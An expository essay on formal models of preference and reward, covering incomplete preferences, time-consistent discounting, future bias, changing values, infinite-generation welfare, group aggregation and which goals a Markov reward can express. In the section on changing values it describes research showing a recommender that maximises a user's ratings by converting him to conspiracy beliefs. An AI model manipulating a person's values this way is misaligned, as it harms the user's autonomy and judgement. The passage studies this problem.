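Representing a ranking with a set of utility functions still requires some form of continuity. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) proves that a ranking can be represented by a set of bounded utility functions exactly when it satisfies independence and a suitable continuity condition. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) studies a weaker condition on how a ranking behaves as the probabilities in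 a mixture change. Every ranking that a set of utility functions can represent meets this condition. The converse holds when the space of options has countably many dimensions but can fail when it has more.

If Idris also shared Vera's view of torture, no set of ordinary utility functions would represent him. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) covers such people by allowing utilities that are not single numbers. Its framework includes both lexicographic lists and sets of functions.

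### Trading down

An agent with unranked options can be exploited. Suppose Idris holds the better law offer, L⁺, and somebody asks him to trade it for O. Neither is better, so he may agree. He may then agree to trade O for L for the same reason. If he makes both trades, he has given up L⁺ for L, the same job with £500 less.

Gustafsson uses a money pump of this kind to defend completeness. This pump is weaker than the one against Nora's circular preferences, because Nora wanted to make each exchange, while Idris is only willing to and could refuse at either stage. But if each exchange is rationally permissible, it seems a rational person can end up with something worse than what he had, for no reason.

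The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that Idris needs only one extra rule, never to choose an option worse than one he has already turned down. Idris turned down L⁺ when he gave it up for O, so he now refuses L, which is worse than L⁺. He can still move between law and music, and he never has to act against a preference, because he uses the rule only to choose among options he was free to take or leave. In this respect he is better off than the holder of the Allais ticket, who could avoid losing money only by refusing a swap she wanted.

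Following the rule requires remembering which options one has turned down. If two people hold O and are offered L, but only one of them has already turned down L⁺, only that person must refuse L. A policy based only on the current job and the current offer would treat them the same. Once L⁺ is on his list, Idris can forget that he also turned down L. But he needs separate entries for options that are unranked against each other, so the list can grow long.

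The rule violates Gustafsson's principle that only what can still happen should matter, which he also uses against Allais's choices. The principle seems too strict here, because Idris has no preference between O and L and so loses nothing by his own standards if he bases the choice on the past.

The rule needs an exception for bad luck. If the orchestra goes bankrupt and his only options are L and unemployment, he should obviously take the law job. But a literal reading of the rule would forbid him to choose either, because both are worse than the L⁺ he turned down.

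A simpler rule is to exchange something only for something better. This also stops the exploiter, and Idris needs to know only what he currently holds. But he would then keep the first career he was offered and refuse every unranked alternative.

### Two sealed envelopes

The philosopher Caspar Hare found a different problem for people with incomplete preferences, called opaque sweetening. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin to decide which of two envelopes will contain the law contract and which the orchestra contract. She seals them and then adds £500 a year to whichever contract is in the left one. Idris doesn't know how the coin landed. Should he take the left envelope?

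The left envelope gives him an even chance of each career with the extra £500, and the right an even chance of each without it. Suppose the money again adds 0.1 under both of his utility functions. The left envelope is then worth 8.1 and the right 8 under the security function, and 7.1 and 7 under the music function. Both functions rank the left envelope higher, so he should take it. Independence and transitivity also require him to take the left, because we can add the £500 to one career at a time, and each addition improves the lottery.

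But Idris also knows that he would have no preference if he could see inside. If law is on the left, he is comparing L⁺ with O, and if the orchestra is on the left, he is comparing O plus £500 with L. He ranks neither pair. It seems strange that he must prefer the left envelope when he is certain that he wouldn't prefer its contents.

Hare thinks Idris should choose the left envelope, because the money gives him a reason to take it and he has no reason to take the right one. This is persuasive as long as the contents are hidden, because Idris can't say which career he would be giving up. Someone else might care only about how the actual contents compare, and so regard both envelopes as permissible. A set of utility functions can't represent that value, and she would have to give up independence as well as completeness.

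## Must an agent want tomorrow what it wants today?

Idris can't rank his two careers, but he feels the same way about them every day. Other people have a definite ranking that changes a month later. An agent is time consistent if a plan that is best now is still best when its later steps arrive. The plan can cover what to do if the agent learns something new, so a woman who cancels a picnic because of rain is not inconsistent.

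The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms apply to one ranking at one time, so an agent can satisfy them every day and still keep changing its plans. A Markov reward rules this out, because Bowling and colleagues need an extra axiom for it, under which adding the same first step to two histories never reverses their ranking.

### A hundred dollars today or 110 tomorrow

Suppose Marta values A dollars received in D days at A/(1 + D). She can have $100 on some date or $110 a day later.

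| When she would get the $100 | Value of $100 | Value of $110 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 55 |
| In 9 days | 10 | 10 |
| In 30 days | 3.23 | 3.44 |

A month ahead, Marta plans to wait for the $110. Once the $100 is less than nine days away, she decides to take it instead, although she has learned nothing new. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) report in *Time Consistent Discounting* that many people have both preferences. Economists call Marta's formula hyperbolic discounting.

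If Marta instead multiplied the value of money by 0.95 for each day of delay, the $110 would be worth 1.045 times as much as the $100, whether she was choosing for today or for next year. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that a fixed factor is the only consistent way to weight the future by its distance. Let λ(n) be the weight of something n years away. In 1956, a man dividing his spending between 1957 and 1958 compares λ(1) with λ(2). In 1957, he compares λ(0) with λ(1). He will keep to his earlier decision only if λ(2)/λ(1) equals λ(1)/λ(0), and the same holds for every other pair of years. Each year of delay must therefore multiply the weight by the same factor k, so λ(n) = kⁿ.

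Weights that depend on the calendar are a different matter. Strotz might care more about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason doesn't grow stronger as the day approaches. Lattimore and Hutter cover both kinds of weight. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. They prove that the agent is time consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a constant αₖ such that

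d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

The weights can follow any pattern, as long as the agent never changes their ratios. If a ratio did change, somebody could design a choice that made the agent reverse its preference. Suppose an agent first weights two dates 2 to 1 and later 3 to 1, and can have a reward of 1 on the first date or 2.5 on the second. It will first prefer the later reward, by 2.5 to 2, and then the earlier one, by 3 to 2.5. Small changes do little harm, however, as Lattimore and Hutter show for rounding errors in the weights.

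Consistency is therefore different from patience. An agent that halves the value of a reward for each day of delay is extremely impatient but consistent. An agent that doesn't discount at all is consistent too, and so is one that counts all rewards equally until a fixed date and ignores everything after it.

An agent that always plans over exactly two steps, the current one and the next, is inconsistent because its horizon moves with it. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, such an agent can collect a single reward, worth ½ at the first step, ⅔ at the second, ¾ at the third and so on. At the first step it plans to wait and take the ⅔. At the second step it can see the ¾, so it waits again, and it continues this way without ever collecting anything. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of moving horizon, though Lattimore and Hutter think that few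 games have rewards that would cause such a serious problem.

### Binding a later self or bargaining with it

Strotz described two strategies for people who know their plans will change. One is to commit themselves. He took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. Commitment lets Marta carry out her present plan exactly, but she can't then respond to new tastes or opportunities, which Strotz thought was why people don't commit themselves more often. He was inclined to let people bind themselves only if they did so a couple of years ahead, when none of the dates involved is close enough to distort their judgement.

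The other strategy is to choose the best plan among those one will actually follow. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 now, or take 1 now and choose at the next step between 3 at once and 1 followed by 3. At first it gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2:

| Rewards | Value at the first step | Value of what remains at the second step |
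|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | – |
| 1, then 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, then 1, then 3 | 9 | 6 |

The last plan looks best at the first step. But by the second step the agent weights the second reward three times as heavily as the third, so it will take the reward of 3 immediately. An agent that foresees this should take the reward of 4.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that the players always have an equilibrium, a policy that no player can improve on by changing only its own action. There may be several equilibria. The two-step agent should act exactly when its next self would wait, so it can act at odd steps or at even steps, and it collects ½ in one case and ⅔ in the other. The method also requires the agent to know exactly how its weights will change.

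If Marta looks at her table and decides that one day can't be worth half her money, she has used consistency to correct a mistake. Other changes in ranking are harder to dismiss as mistakes.

### An operation yesterday or tomorrow

Parfit (1984) imagined a patient who wakes in hospital and can't remember the previous day. *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (Dougherty, 2015) uses a version in which a nurse tells the patient that he either had a painful four-hour operation yesterday or will have a painful one-hour operation tomorrow. Most people would hope to have had the longer operation already, even though it means more pain in total. Before either date, they would have preferred the shorter one.

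Lattimore and Hutter's definition allows this change. It concerns only choices, and no choice can affect the past, so the weights an agent gives to past steps make no difference. But the model also can't represent what the patient hopes. A utility function over whole histories doesn't help, because it has to rank four hours of pain on one day against one hour on another, and that ranking can't change over time.

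Hopes about the past can still affect what people do. Dougherty argued in earlier work that someone who is averse to risk and biased towards the future will buy insurance that is certain to lose her money. Suppose she will have either a four-hour operation on Tuesday or a one-hour operation on Thursday, and will not remember Tuesday. She considers an hour of past pain a fifth as bad as an hour of future pain, and will pay a little extra to have more money in whichever case she considers worse.

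- On Monday the Tuesday operation seems worse. She accepts a deal that pays £100 if she has it and costs £101 if she doesn't.
- On Wednesday the Thursday operation seems worse, because four past hours count as only 0.8 of an hour. She accepts a deal that pays £100 if she has the Thursday operation and costs £101 if she doesn't.

She is now £1 poorer whatever happens. Foresight doesn't protect her, because if she expects to accept Wednesday's deal anyway, refusing Monday's would leave her £101 poorer in the case she considers worse on Monday. She therefore prefers the certain loss of £1.

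Dougherty's newer examples compare pleasure and pain with other goods. Victoria, too, gives past experiences a fifth of the weight she gives future ones. Beforehand, an hour of sunbathing is worth 10 to her. An hour of mowing is worth −10, but the tidy lawn is worth 15, so mowing comes to 5 and she decides to sunbathe. Once the hour has passed, the sunbathing counts for 2, while mowing would have come to 13 (−2 + 15), and she regrets her choice. She also spends five unpleasant hours clearing rubbish from a riverbank, which she had judged to be her fair share. Once they are over, they seem to her no worse than one future hour of the same work, and she wonders whether she has done enough.

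The riverbank example depends on how Victoria measures a sacrifice. She could measure it by how unpleasant the work was at the time, and still be glad that it is over. Her relief would then not affect how much she owes. Kauppinen, in *Agency, Experience, and Future Bias*, also thinks that such cases justify only a limited rejection of future bias. The insurance example is harder to answer, because it involves only pain and money.

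Parfit observed that the bias toward the future doesn't extend to events that give people pride or shame. The philosopher David Brink, for instance, remarked that he might prefer a small disgrace in the future to a large one in the past. Dougherty builds on this remark to suggest that the bias is arbitrary. But perhaps pain matters mainly while it lasts or approaches, whereas disgrace matters as part of a whole life. An accurate model of someone with these preferences would need a ranking of pains that changes with the date and a ranking of disgraces that doesn't.

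### Wanting to be changed

People also set out to change what they care about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions practising an art form to appreciate it better, and adopting a new way of life. The philosopher L. A. Paul has written about experiences, such as having a first child, that can change people's values in ways they can't foresee. Agnes Callard has written about aspirants, who try to acquire a value they don't yet fully grasp, for example by taking a class to learn to love music.

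Suppose Marta is about to start university. She values a year as an engineer at 10 and a year as a teacher at 4, and thinks there is an even chance that her studies will reverse the two numbers. By her present values, she would lose 6 for each year of her career if that happened, so she should accept a loss of up to 3 a year to prevent it, perhaps by avoiding lectures that might change her mind. An agent with a fixed utility function has the same reason to guard against a change in its values as against a takeover by someone with different aims. But Marta may think that an education ought to be able to change her, and want to leave her later self free to adopt new goals.

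*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what an assistant should do when a person's reward function can change from step to step and the assistant's actions can influence it. If no policy is best by all the reward functions the person might come to have, somebody has to decide which of those functions should count.

Judging every step by the person's initial values can lock those values in. A therapy chatbot designed this way might keep encouraging a patient's unhealthy ways of thinking because he endorsed them at the start. Judging each step by the person's values at that step can instead reward the system for changing them. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. Over more than two steps, a system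 that maximises the total of his ratings will always convert him.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives. All of them either led to undesirable influence or were so cautious that doing nothing was often the only optimal policy. Adding Bob's current values to the description of the state doesn't help, because somebody still has to decide which values to judge by. Nobody can make that decision from the numbers either, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem welcome. For example, the story could be about Marta's education instead of Bob's conversion.

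Even the person's own judgment may not be a guide to which life is better. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he became one, so he will prefer whichever life he isn't leading.

Many people have preferences about their own preferences, as when a smoker wishes he didn't want cigarettes. A utility function can represent these by including a person's future values among the facts it evaluates. Marta could assign a high utility to becoming someone who loves music. But she would have to decide in advance which changes are good, so her utility function wouldn't express openness to changes she can't foresee. If she instead assigned a high utility to satisfying whatever values she ends up with, she would have no objection to being brainwashed into easily satisfied ones.

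*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* discusses another patch, which is to assume that people never change their values but only learn what they want. Suppose Marta doesn't know whether she is suited to engineering or teaching. One is worth 10 a year to her and the other 4, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Without the lectures, either career is worth 7 on average. If the lectures reveal the answer, she can expect 10, so she should give up as much as 3 a year to attend them, the same amount she would have given up to avoid them when she judged by fixed values.

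This restores consistency, but only for changes an agent does not foresee. A consistent learner's estimate today equals the average of the estimates she expects to have later. If Marta already foresees that the lectures will make her love teaching, she should rate teaching highly now. The assumption therefore excludes Callard's aspirant, who knows which way she wants to change but has not yet changed. It also gives no guidance to someone who is fully informed and whose values change anyway.

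It is also hard to tell learning from other kinds of change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examined people's moral choices over repeated sessions. Two groups gradually based their decisions on fewer features of each case. They might have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later choices the better guide to their values. But if they had stopped considering all the information, their earlier choices would be the better guide.

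### Treating every generation alike

Strotz wrote that "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals". This is literally true for a planner who thinks about future generations. If she discounts welfare by 1 per cent a year, someone alive today counts as much as about 150 people living 500 years from now. Many people find this unacceptable, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that all generations should have equal weight.

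A planner can discount without favouring anybody if the discount represents the risk that later people will not exist. With a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, someone who would live in 500 years counts for 0.61 times as much as someone alive today, because there is a 39 per cent chance that nobody will be alive then. But this justifies a discount rate only as high as the actual risk. If humanity has some chance of lasting for ever, the expected total may still be infinite.

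Equal weights are time consistent, since their ratios never change, but they cause other problems in an endless future. Strotz noted that dividing a limited stock of goods equally among infinitely many generations makes no sense, because each would get nothing. Wyeth and Hutter's example without discounting, the basis for Nora's endlessly postponed operation, gives a reward of 1 − 1/t to an agent that first acts at step t. Apart from an initial zero, these are the rewards that the two-step agent kept postponing. That agent repeatedly abandoned its plan, but the undiscounted agent has no best plan to begin with. If the reward were timber from a growing forest, an impartial planner would always have a reason to leave the trees for one more generation. Lattimore and Hutter allow undiscounted rewards if, under any given policy, the value still to come shrinks to zero. Every policy in this example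 meets that condition, so guaranteeing a best policy requires a stronger one.

Ranking whole futures is also difficult, because two requirements that seem modest can contradict each other. The first is that swapping the welfare of two generations should make no difference. The second is that making one generation better off without harming any other should be an improvement. They conflict if "swapping" includes rearranging infinitely many generations. Suppose generations 2, 4, 6 and so on are well off and all others are badly off. Making generation 1 well off is an improvement by the second requirement. But both futures have infinitely many well-off generations and infinitely many badly off ones, so each is a rearrangement of the other, and the first requirement ranks them equally.

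Allowing only finitely many swaps removes the contradiction, but the two requirements are still hard to combine. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, explored how axioms for an infinite future lead to impatience. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, summarise his result as showing that no continuous ranking can meet both requirements. Continuous here means roughly that tiny changes to every generation's welfare never cause a sudden jump in the ranking. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no utility function can meet both requirements, even a discontinuous one.

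The argument matches the generations one to one with the fractions between 0 and 1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, x(r) is the future in which a generation is well off exactly when its fraction is below r. Making one more generation in x(r) well off must raise the utility, which leaves a gap between the old and new values. If s is greater than r, x(s) has infinitely many more well-off generations than x(r). After at most one swap of generations, x(s) is therefore also better than the improved version of x(r), so the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for r. Every real number between 0 and 1 must then have its own separate gap. This is impossible, because every gap contains a fraction and there are far fewer fractions than real numbers.

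Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that a ranking can meet both requirements if it doesn't have to come from a utility function. Greinecker and Nielsen prove that such a ranking can even avoid ties between almost all pairs of futures, contrary to an earlier claim. However, these proofs rely on the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain mathematical objects exist without giving any way to construct them. Later work showed that any proof that such a ranking exists requires a strong form of that axiom, so nobody can write down a ranking of this kind for an agent to follow.

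In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) construct an explicit alternative by weakening the second requirement. Their function has to count a change as an improvement only if it harms no generation and benefits all but finitely many. Suppose the possible levels of welfare are 1, 2, 3 and so on. The function first compares how many generations are at level 1, and fewer is better. If the numbers are equal and finite, it compares level 2, and so on. If two futures have the same first generation, removing it never changes their ranking, so the function is time consistent. Such a function exists only if the possible levels contain no series that is endless both upwards and downwards, so the levels cannot be all the positive and negative whole numbers.

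The function treats generations equally, but few people who want equal treatment would accept its rankings. If everyone is at level 2 for ever, raising one generation to level 1,000 makes no difference. If everyone is at level 1, raising every second generation to level 1,000 makes no difference either. The function also ranks a future with everyone at level 2 above one in which a single generation is at level 1 and all the others are at level 1,000,000.

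### A patient partner and an impatient one

A group can be inconsistent even if each of its members is consistent. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example of an agent with competing aims of work and play, and the example applies equally well to two people. Suppose that each day a couple can either work on their house or take the day off. He cares only about days off, which are worth 0.5 each, and discounts by a factor of 0.5 a day. She cares only about the work, which is worth 0.3 a day, and discounts by a factor of 0.9. They choose the plan with the highest sum of their two values.

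| Plan | His value | Her value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the day off | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| One day off, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Two days off, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

They take today off and agree to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow they face the same table, so they take another day off. If they keep doing this, they end up with the worst of the four plans.

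Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights avoids this problem in general. The proof assumes that the individual preferences and the group's preferences are time consistent and satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, and that every member has some influence. A theorem of Harsanyi's then implies that the group's value is a weighted sum of the members' values. Suppose he is indifferent between two plans and she is not. Only her preference affects how strongly the group favours one of them, so the group must discount at her rate. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that it must also discount at his, which is possible only if the two rates are equal.

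The couple can stick to their plan if they let the weights depend on the past. After each day, they multiply each partner's weight by that partner's discount factor. Tomorrow his weight is 0.5 and hers is 0.9, so a day off is worth 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 and a day of work is worth 0.9 · 0.3 = 0.27, and they work as planned. Even if each partner's reward is Markov, the couple's joint reward is not, because it depends on how long they have been following the plan. However, they only need to remember one extra number for each partner, not the whole past.

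This makes the couple consistent by letting their preferences on the first day govern every later day. After ten days, his weight relative to hers has fallen to about 1 in 350. He still wants a day off as much as he did at the start, but his wishes hardly count any more. If the same rule is applied to generations instead of days, people have to carry out their ancestors' preferences for ever. Pitis regards this as a strong argument against relying on consistency over long periods.

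He proposes two compromises. The couple could reset the weights every N days, which would give them one day off in each period. Or they could let the influence of past weights fade at a rate set by a number η between 0 and 1. To test the second idea, he supposes that tastes shift over the first ten days, until a day off is valuable only if they have not had one recently.

| η | Resulting plan | Value by the first day's standards |
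|---|---|---|
| 0 | Five days off, then one every ten days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Three days off, then one every ten days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | One day off, 14 days of work, then one day off every ten days | 3.105 |
| 1 | One day off, then work for ever | 3.200 |

With η at 0.9, the couple adapt to their new tastes and the plan loses only 3 per cent of its value by the first day's standards, but they are no longer strictly consistent. The axioms don't determine η. They also don't determine the group's overall discount factor, which Pitis calls a normative question and leaves open.

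## Can value depend on how a result came about or on which options stay open?

The couple with different time preferences could keep to their plan only if their joint reward depended on the past. Many ordinary moral judgements depend on the past too. Suppose Jonas would rather spend his Friday off fishing than driving his neighbour to the airport, but he promised on Monday to drive her, so he thinks driving is better. Friday itself would look the same to him if he hadn't promised. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, so it has to give the drive the same number in both cases.

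### One event before two histories

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They must satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two histories, or lotteries over histories, and let t be a single step, made up of an observation and an action. Write t·A for the history that begins with t and continues with A. For every t there must be a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all A and B,

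1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A

The axiom is easiest to understand when γ(t) = 1, because both sides are then 50–50 lotteries. Let t be the promise, A a Friday spent driving and B a Friday spent fishing. The left lottery gives an even chance of a promise kept by driving or a fishing trip with no promise. The right lottery gives an even chance of a promise broken by fishing or a drive with no promise. The promise, the drive and the fishing trip each have a probability of one half in both lotteries, so the axiom requires Jonas to be indifferent. But he prefers the left lottery, because he cares which Friday follows the promise.

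No other value of γ(t) helps. In terms of utilities, the axiom becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

An earlier step can shrink or remove the difference in value between two continuations, but never reverse it. Suppose driving is worth 3 to Jonas whether or not he has made a promise, while fishing is worth 5 without a promise and −4 after one. The left side, which is how much more driving is worth than fishing after a promise, is then 7. The right side is −2γ(t), which is never positive, so the two sides cannot be equal.

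The theorem says that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they have a utility function u, a reward r and a discount γ with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every step t and history h. The proof is short. The first four axioms supply a utility function, which we can shift so that the empty history is worth 0. Let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Applying the fifth axiom to h and the empty history then gives the formula directly. In the other direction, the formula implies that u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) equals r(t) for every A. It therefore has the same value for A and B, and rearranging that equation gives the axiom. Bowling and colleagues have also published a computer-checked version.

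The discount comes from the preferences and can differ from step to step. If someone values one day of a certain kind at 10 and two such days in a row at 19, the discount for that kind of day is 19/10 − 1 = 0.9. Most learning algorithms use the same discount at every step, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the fifth axiom to that case.

Desert and consent have the same structure as the promise. A fine is appropriate if the driver was speeding and unjust if she wasn't. An operation can be a benefit if the patient agreed to it and an assault if he refused. In both cases, an earlier event reverses the ranking of two later ones. These values violate none of the first four axioms, so a utility function over whole histories can represent them. Dropping continuity, one of those axioms, doesn't make a Markov reward suitable either. Shakerinava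 and colleagues prove that, with a fixed discount, the same formula then holds for lists of numbers, so an earlier step still can't reverse a ranking.

### A life that improves

The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1991 that two lives can contain moments that are just as good and bad and still differ in value. One life begins with deprivation and setbacks and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other has the same ups and downs in reverse order. Most people think the first life is better.

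If γ is always 1, the order of the moments does not affect their sum. If γ is fixed below 1, the declining life has the higher value, because its good years come first. If γ varies, the improving life can have the higher value. Suppose a bad year has a reward of 2 and a discount of 1, and a good year has a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.5. A bad year followed by a good one is then worth 12, and the reverse order is worth 11. But this works only because everything after a good year counts half as much, including another good year.

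Directly rewarding each improvement causes a different problem. Abel and Ho describe a runner who sets herself the goal of beating the previous day's time. Unless she also minds getting slower, her best plan is to keep slowing down so that she can improve again. Similarly, suppose each year of a life has a value from 0 to 10, and each point of improvement over the previous year earns a bonus of 2. A life that alternates between 4 and 8 then totals 20 every two years (4 + 8, plus a bonus of 8), while a steady life at 8 totals 16.

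An equal penalty for each decline removes this incentive. With a bonus or penalty of 1 per point, all the changes add up to the last year's value minus the first year's. This rule still favours improvement, but it violates the fifth axiom:

| Life | Sum of the years | Last year minus first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 6, 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 5, 3, 7 | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| 5, 6, 6 | 17 | 1 | 18 |

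Adding the same first year to both lives reverses their ranking. If the length of the life is known, the agent only needs to track its age, because the rule amounts to ignoring the first year and counting the last one twice.

In one of Velleman's examples, a person has ten troubled years of marriage and then many happy years. In one version, she divorces and quickly finds a better husband. In the other, the troubles lead to a stronger marriage with the same man. Even if each year is as pleasant in one version as in the other, she may regard the ten years as wasted in the first and as the foundation of her happiness in the second. A model can represent this difference only if it keeps track of earlier events and how they contributed to later ones.

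### Two goals without a Markov reward

Abel and colleagues used two examples, each with two states and two actions, to prove that some goals have no Markov reward. In the first, the only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the left state and action 1 in the right state. An agent that takes action 2 in the left state never reaches the right one. A policy that takes action 2 in both states therefore produces the same history, and no reward can give it a lower value.

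This goal violates one of Bowling and colleagues' assumptions rather than one of their axioms. They assume that one policy is at least as good as another exactly when its histories, from some length onwards, are at least as good. They treat such examples as a reason not to define goals as sets of policies, because the agent could achieve this goal only by experiencing something impossible. But people care about what they would do in situations that never arise. A civil servant may want to be someone who would refuse a bribe, even if nobody offers her one, and people value a friend's loyalty partly for what he would do in a crisis that may never come.

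The second example has the same structure as Nora's liking for routine. Applied to Jonas, the two acceptable policies are to promise on Monday and drive on Friday, or to stay silent on Monday and fish on Friday. Any Markov reward that makes both optimal also makes it optimal to promise and then fish. This goal violates the fifth axiom because his choice on Monday reverses how his options rank on Friday.

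For any known finite environment, a designer can use an efficient algorithm from Abel and colleagues to construct a suitable reward or find out that none exists. The algorithm calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, then searches for a reward that ranks these policies above every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in a single action. However, even if a goal has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

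### Being able to turn back

Suppose a hiker wants to reach a summit and always be able to return to her hut, whether or not she does. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal, because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. They represent these goals with a reward R(s, a, τ), where s is the current state, a is the action and τ is the full set of probabilities for moving from one state to another. The hiker could get a reward of 1 for reaching the summit and −1 whenever she enters a place from which she can't reach the hut.

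Skalse and Abate prove that in any one environment an ordinary Markov reward can produce the same ranking of policies as a reward that depends on τ. For the hiker, someone would list every place with no way back and attach the penalty to it. But no single ordinary reward is right in every environment, unless the dependence on τ makes no real difference. A ledge is acceptable with a fixed rope but not without one, even though a hiker who climbs past it and never needs the rope makes the same movements in both cases.

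Skalse and Abate argue that writing such a list defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, because an agent should be able to pursue its goal in an unknown environment. They also sketch a method by which an agent that learns a map could make the list itself. The hiker could also use expected reward, as Alice did to value a child she never saw, and score each history by the probability that she can still get back. As in Alice's case, this would mix beliefs with values, here the hiker's beliefs about ropes.

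Giving a machine modal goals can have practical benefits. A robot trained in an imperfect simulation may underestimate some dangers, so a rule against entering places from which it could quickly reach danger gives it a safety margin. Which options stay open matters here only as a means to safety, whereas the hiker may care about an open option for its own sake.

### Freedom and the last apple

The economist Amartya Sen argued that freedom of choice can matter apart from what people choose. A person who is fasting may eat as little as one who is starving, but only the person fasting could have chosen to eat. In standard decision theory, a set of options is worth as much as its best member, so removing options that a person would never choose does not reduce the set's value.

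Uncertainty makes extra options valuable even in the standard theory. A woman who doesn't know whether she will prefer the sea or the mountains next summer should pay extra for an open ticket. If she is already sure she will choose the sea, the open ticket is worth no more than a ticket to the sea under the standard theory, but on Sen's view it may still be worth more.

This additional value is hard to measure. In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that counting the options is the only way to rank sets of options by freedom that meets three simple conditions: all sets with a single option offer equal freedom, two options offer more freedom than one of them alone, and adding the same new option to two sets never changes their ranking. Under this ranking, three terrible options offer as much freedom as three excellent ones, which Sen found unacceptable. Weighting the options by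 their quality avoids this, but then how much freedom people have depends on what they value.

Sen also described choices that depend on the menu. A polite guest takes an apple from a basket of two but takes nothing if only one is left. No utility function over "apple" and "nothing" fits both choices, because she seems to prefer the apple in the first case and nothing in the second. Redescribing the options solves this easily, because she can explain why taking the last apple is different.

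Even a Markov reward can represent her politeness. A step consists of an observation and an action, so taking the only apple in a basket and taking one of two are different steps. The reward can depend on any options the agent can currently see, but not on options that have disappeared from view or on whether a path further ahead leads back to the hut, unless the state description includes this information.

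### How much does the agent have to remember?

The most direct fix is to include the whole history in the state, so that every reward that depends on the past becomes Markov. But with 10 possible observations and 4 actions, there are 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, histories after ten steps. A learner that tried a billion histories a second would need about four months to try each one once, and 13 years if there were an eleventh step.

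Jonas needs much less memory, because he only has to know whether he has an outstanding promise. He could write the promise in his diary and read the diary every morning, so that his latest observation would always include it. But if his reward depended on the diary, he could escape the promise by tearing out the page.

A reward machine keeps the memory inside the reward instead. It has a fixed number of internal states, changes state in response to events, and gives rewards that depend on its state. Jonas's machine needs two states, "promise outstanding" and "no promise outstanding". *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that this is enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so standard learning algorithms can use it. The paper also extends the machines to noisy rewards, such as payments for ore of varying purity.

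A reward machine can't count without limit. If a woman wants to return every favour she receives, a machine with 100 states can track at most 99 outstanding favours. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) adds counting without a fixed limit and conditions that refer to earlier observations. Few people owe more than 99 favours, so the main advantage in a case like this is probably that the reward is simpler to describe.

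In general, the smallest sufficient memory depends on the preferences. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, shows how to derive it for problems with a fixed end date. He groups two histories together if they meet three conditions:

- They end in the same physical state.
- Every plan for the future is exactly as good after one as after the other.
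- They still belong together after any further step that is the same for both.

Haskell proves that, under his assumptions, no smaller memory would let the agent evaluate its plans step by step. Those assumptions require preferences to be complete, continuous and consistent over time, among other conditions, so adding memory still doesn't let the agent represent the values that those axioms exclude. The 10¹⁶ histories might reduce to two groups per physical state for Jonas, but hardly at all for someone who agrees with Velleman, because almost any early event could later become important to the story.

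### When any behaviour counts as optimal

Unrestricted memory also makes the theory empty, because any policy is then optimal for some reward, as Kosoy noted about semi-instrumental rewards. The reward can be 1 whenever the agent takes an action the policy allows given the history so far, and 0 otherwise. This reward only restates the policy, so it doesn't explain the agent's behaviour or predict anything the policy doesn't already specify.

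Kosoy's narrower instrumental rewards depend only on what some series of actions could reveal about the current state. Jonas's promise can still count, because he could ask his neighbour and she would remember it. But suppose he made a promise to a dying friend, with no witnesses or written record. After the friend's death, nothing Jonas could do would reveal whether he had made it, so a reward of this kind can't depend on it. Many people think such promises are still binding.

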